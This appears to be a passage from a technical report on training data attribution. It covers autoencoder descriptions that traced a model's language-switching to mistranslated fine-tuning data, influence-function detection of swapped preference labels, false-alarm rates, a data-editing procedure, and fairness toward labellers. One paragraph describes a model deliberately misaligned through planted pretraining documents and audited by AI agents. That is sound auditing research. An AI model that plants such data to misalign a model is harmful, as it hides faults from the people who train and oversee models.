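In its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also traced a behaviour to training data without using attribution scores. Early checkpoints of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards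 descriptions that make the rebuilt activation accurate.

The researchers read these descriptions for five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. Well before the reply began, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language it would be in, and almost never any other foreign language. In the Russian case, references to Russian appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

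This made them suspect that someone had translated the prompts of some SFT examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, says the method helped researchers find the training data that caused the behaviour. The paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis, and it reports no retraining without the faulty examples. A developer should correct them anyway, because an English question with a Russian answer is a mistake in the data whether or not it caused the behaviour.

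An appendix covers a failure in which the model kept giving an answer such as 48 when its own working gave 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, and they used the descriptions to investigate.

The descriptions that natural language autoencoders give of a model's activations can suggest hypotheses but are not evidence by themselves. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder for a small Qwen model whose training started from implausible descriptions. It rebuilt activations almost as accurately as the normal version, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible.

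Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that investigators can search the wrong stage of training. They asked AI agents to explain the behaviour of a model that someone had deliberately misaligned, partly by adding documents about a made-up study to its pretraining data. Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the data. The agents with full access mostly searched the post-training examples, apparently treating them as the likely source of misalignment.

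### Using scores to check human labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution can find human labellers' mistakes in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They trained a reward model, which learns from people's choices between two answers and then scores new answers during reinforcement learning. The model was built from Llama 3 and trained on 15,000 choices from a public Anthropic dataset, after the researchers had swapped 6.56 per cent of the labels so that the longer answer won. They then used an influence function to estimate how much each training label increased the model's loss on 2,629 other pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer.

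The scores separated swapped labels from the rest with an AUC of 0.80. Chance is 0.5, and the best simple alternative reached 0.62. For labels swapped to reward flattery, the AUC was 0.71. The method also found more swapped labels than GPT-4o did at the same false-alarm rate.

Even with an AUC of 0.80, a reviewer still has a lot to read. When the method caught 80 per cent of the labels swapped for length, it also flagged 34 per cent of the others. A reviewer would have to read about 5,500 pairs to find 787 of the 984 swapped labels, or about one swapped label in every seven pairs read. The same number of pairs chosen at random would contain about 360 swapped labels.

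Min and colleagues then scored the original labels and asked four people to judge the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores and 100 random pairs. Two of the reviewers had co-written the paper, but none of the four could see the original labels.

| Query | Pairs judged | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer preferred | 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
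| Shorter answer preferred | 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Less flattering answer preferred | 100 most harmful | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Less flattering answer preferred | 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The scores are useful for deciding which pairs to read first. For length, wrong labels were 3.6 times as common among the flagged pairs as among random ones. The scores are much less useful for correcting labels automatically, because swapping all 100 flagged labels would fix 47 and break 38.

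The paper does test automatic swapping, on the data with the planted length bias. Swapping the 9.84 per cent of labels with the most harmful scores raised accuracy on pairs with a shorter preferred answer from 49.9 to 64.1 per cent, but those pairs had also served as the query. On pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, accuracy fell from 44.9 to 38.1 per cent. Over both sets together, it rose only from about 47 to 49 per cent, so neither the original model nor the retrained one beat chance. The edit made the reward model favour shorter answers, but there is little sign that it predicted people's preferences any better.

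The choice of query mattered as much as the method. When Min and colleagues used pairs from a different dataset as the query, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.62. When they used pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, it fell to 0.20, which means the ranking was nearly reversed.

A final experiment tested whether scores could help a novice labeller, Bob, imitate an expert, Alice. Both are formulas that weigh correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. Using the scores to adjust Bob's weights brought his labels closer to Alice's, but no person took part, so the experiment does not show whether a human labeller could learn from the scores.

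### Other evidence about reviewers

Few other studies have measured how people work with attribution scores. Most studies simulate the reviewer, as Koh and Liang did with spam. In *Responsibility* (2022), a simulated reviewer who checked the top-scored fifth of a dataset found 24 more mislabelled examples than one who checked in random order. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes CINCER, a system that involves a real person. When a new label looks suspicious, CINCER uses influence functions to find the training examples that made it look suspicious, and the person can relabel the new example, the old ones or both. This is sensible because the old labels may be the wrong ones.

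Real data also contains oddities that are not label errors. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) used two datasets in which some labels were deliberately wrong. For one misclassified test image in each dataset, it examined the ten most harmful training images. All ten of the handwritten digits had wrong labels, but only three of the ten chest scans did. The other scans included some with strange patterns or artefacts. Automatically relabelling all ten scans would have introduced seven errors.

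Reviewers' expectations also affect their decisions. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), people proposed to delete noisy data, correct labels, repair the labelling process or inspect the data by hand, depending largely on what they already believed had caused the error. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) gave people images that highlighted the pixels behind each prediction and asked them to judge the models. They mostly ignored the highlights and relied on the predictions. That study did not involve data attribution, but it suggests that reviewers may not use the information they get. None of these studies measured whether people who see attribution scores make better decisions about data than people who don't.

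### False alarms when harmful examples are rare

The share of flagged examples that are truly harmful depends on how common harmful examples are. Suppose that a score flags 90 per cent of harmful examples and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. If a share p of the data is harmful, the share of true alarms is

0.9p / [0.9p + 0.01(1 − p)].

The table applies this to a million examples.

| | 5 per cent harmful | 500 in a million harmful |
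|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples flagged | 45,000 | 450 |
| Clean examples flagged | 9,500 | 9,995 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 83% | 4% |

The method is equally good in both columns. Most tests that use planted examples resemble the left column, while searching for a few bad documents in a large corpus resembles the right. For half the flagged examples in the right column to be bad, the method would have to wrongly flag only 0.045 per cent of clean examples.

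A filter can still be useful when few of the examples it flags are harmful. Deleting all 10,445 flagged examples in the right column would remove 90 per cent of the harmful examples and 1 per cent of the clean ones, which may be worthwhile if clean data is plentiful. It isn't worthwhile if the clean examples lost are mostly of one valuable kind, such as the refusals that attribution methods confused with harmful answers in the DATE-LM tests.

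A second method can help if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, both methods flag 405 harmful and about 100 clean examples, so 80 per cent of these are harmful. If the second method also flags half of the clean examples that the first wrongly flagged, about 5,000 clean examples remain and the share that is harmful falls to about 7 per cent.

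### A procedure for changing the data

The steps below combine the checks that worked in the attribution experiments. Their costs are for a 7-billion-parameter model preference-trained on a few hundred thousand pairs, at the $2.50 per GPU-hour implied by Goodfire's figures.

1. Define the behaviour as a rate on a fixed set of prompts, and measure it before and after the training stage. If the earlier checkpoint already shows the behaviour, as it did for most of OLMo 3's habits, the cause is probably in earlier data. Set aside half of the prompts for the final test. Sampling answers takes little compute, and at the price Goodfire paid, an LLM judge can rate 10,000 of them for about $7.

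2. Score the data with at least two different kinds of method, such as a gradient method and an LLM judge. Disagreement can expose a ranking that depends on answer length or shared wording. Two gradient methods are a weaker check because they may share those faults. Goodfire's gradient scores cost $320 and its judge $500.

3. Read about 100 examples each from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, in mixed order and with the scores hidden. The top sample shows how many alarms are true. The middle shows how common the same fault is in ordinary data, without which 47 wrong labels in 100 would be hard to interpret. The bottom can reveal a reversed sign, or examples that counteract the behaviour and should stay. At two minutes each, 300 examples take one reader ten hours. A sample of 100 gives a share only to within about 10 percentage points.

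4. Choose the change that fits what the readers found, and write down the expected result before training. Swapping labels suits pairs with the wrong winner, rewriting suits good prompts with bad answers, and deletion suits text that nobody wants. If the examples come from a faulty reward, translation script or labelling guide, repair that too, or the next dataset will have the same fault. Deletion costs almost nothing, while rewriting requires a source of better answers.

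5. Retrain with several random seeds on the edited data, on the original data and on data with an equal number of random examples changed in the same way. The random arm shows whether the ranking mattered, and the seeds show how much results vary by chance. *GAW-PO* reports about 40 GPU-hours for one run of this size, so five seeds for each of the three datasets take 600 GPU-hours, or $1,500. If single runs typically vary by 3 percentage points, five seeds leave a standard error of about 1.9 points on the difference between two datasets. A real improvement of 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

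6. Test the new models on the prompts set aside in the first step, and on separate tests of safety, needless refusal and general ability. This catches an edit that works only on the prompts behind the scores, and a model that looks safer only because it refuses more or has become less capable. Rewriting answers as refusals made OLMo 2 safer against jailbreaks, for example, but halved its score on XSTest. These tests cost far less than the retraining.

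If a model trained on the edited data does no better than one trained on the randomly changed data, the developer should discard the ranking, however convincing the top examples looked. The readers may still have found individual mistakes worth fixing.

### Costs and adoption

In this procedure, retraining costs more than scoring, and the difference grows when the behaviour comes from pretraining. Training a model like the largest Olmo 3 fifteen times would cost about $41 million. A developer would therefore have to test the change on a smaller model or a shorter run, and the results might not hold for the full-scale model. Paulo and colleagues found that the most harmful examples differ between models, and the small copy of Olmo 3's SFT stage gave usable answers only half the time.

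Scoring is practical for fine-tuning data. Min and colleagues took 11.1 hours to compress the gradients of 100,000 preference pairs and 92 seconds to compute the scores. Compression also reduced storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes, so a developer could keep the gradients and reuse them with new queries. The descriptions that Anthropic used take more preparation. Training a comparable system for a 27-billion-parameter model took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs, not counting the preliminary fine-tuning.

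There is little public evidence that companies use attribution scores to make decisions about production data. Grosse and colleagues had already run influence functions on a 52-billion-parameter model in 2023, so the lack of a method for large models cannot fully explain this. In both production cases above, a search that needed less computation was enough because the fault had an obvious sign, such as an unusual word or an answer in the wrong language. Scores would be more useful for faults without such a sign, but those are also the hardest to confirm by reading. Companies may also use attribution without publishing the results.

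### Blaming or paying people

A company might also use attribution scores to rank the people who produced the data, whether to find careless labellers, accuse someone of poisoning a dataset, or divide payments among authors. A wrong score then harms a person, whereas wrongly deleting one web page from a large corpus usually makes little difference.

Min and colleagues' results show how unfair such a system could be to labellers. If a company had fined labellers for the 100 choices that the length query ranked as most harmful, 38 of the fines would have been for choices that other readers agreed with, and 15 would have been for ties. The query also builds in a preference, so a labeller who favours thorough answers looks careful if it rewards long answers but careless if it rewards short ones.

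False alarms are even worse when they lead to accusations of poisoning. Suppose that one of 1,000 contributors is malicious, and that a score flags a malicious contributor 90 per cent of the time and an innocent one 1 per cent of the time. It will flag about ten innocent people, so the chance that a flagged person is guilty is about 8 per cent. A flag can therefore justify reading someone's contributions, but not removing or naming the contributor. Records of who submitted what, and when, would be better evidence, and the person should have a chance to respond.

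People can disagree about how to divide a payment fairly even when they have measured every example's effect exactly. In the last section's simple regression, 100 redundant examples together gave a behaviour a strength of 0.99, but removing any one of them lowered it by only 0.0001. Suppose that 100 authors each wrote one of those examples, that another author wrote the only example behind a different behaviour of strength 0.5, and that the two behaviours are equally valuable per unit of strength. If a company divides $1,000 in proportion to the effect of removing each example, the lone author gets $981 and the other hundred get about 19 cents each. If it uses Shapley values, the lone author gets $336 and the other hundred share $664.

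Real scores would add measurement error. Two training runs of the same model rank examples somewhat differently, and different families of methods hardly agree, so an author's income could depend on which method the company chose. Authors would also have a reason to write whatever scores well. Some methods give very short texts extreme scores, and an author who knew this could split one article into fifty fragments.
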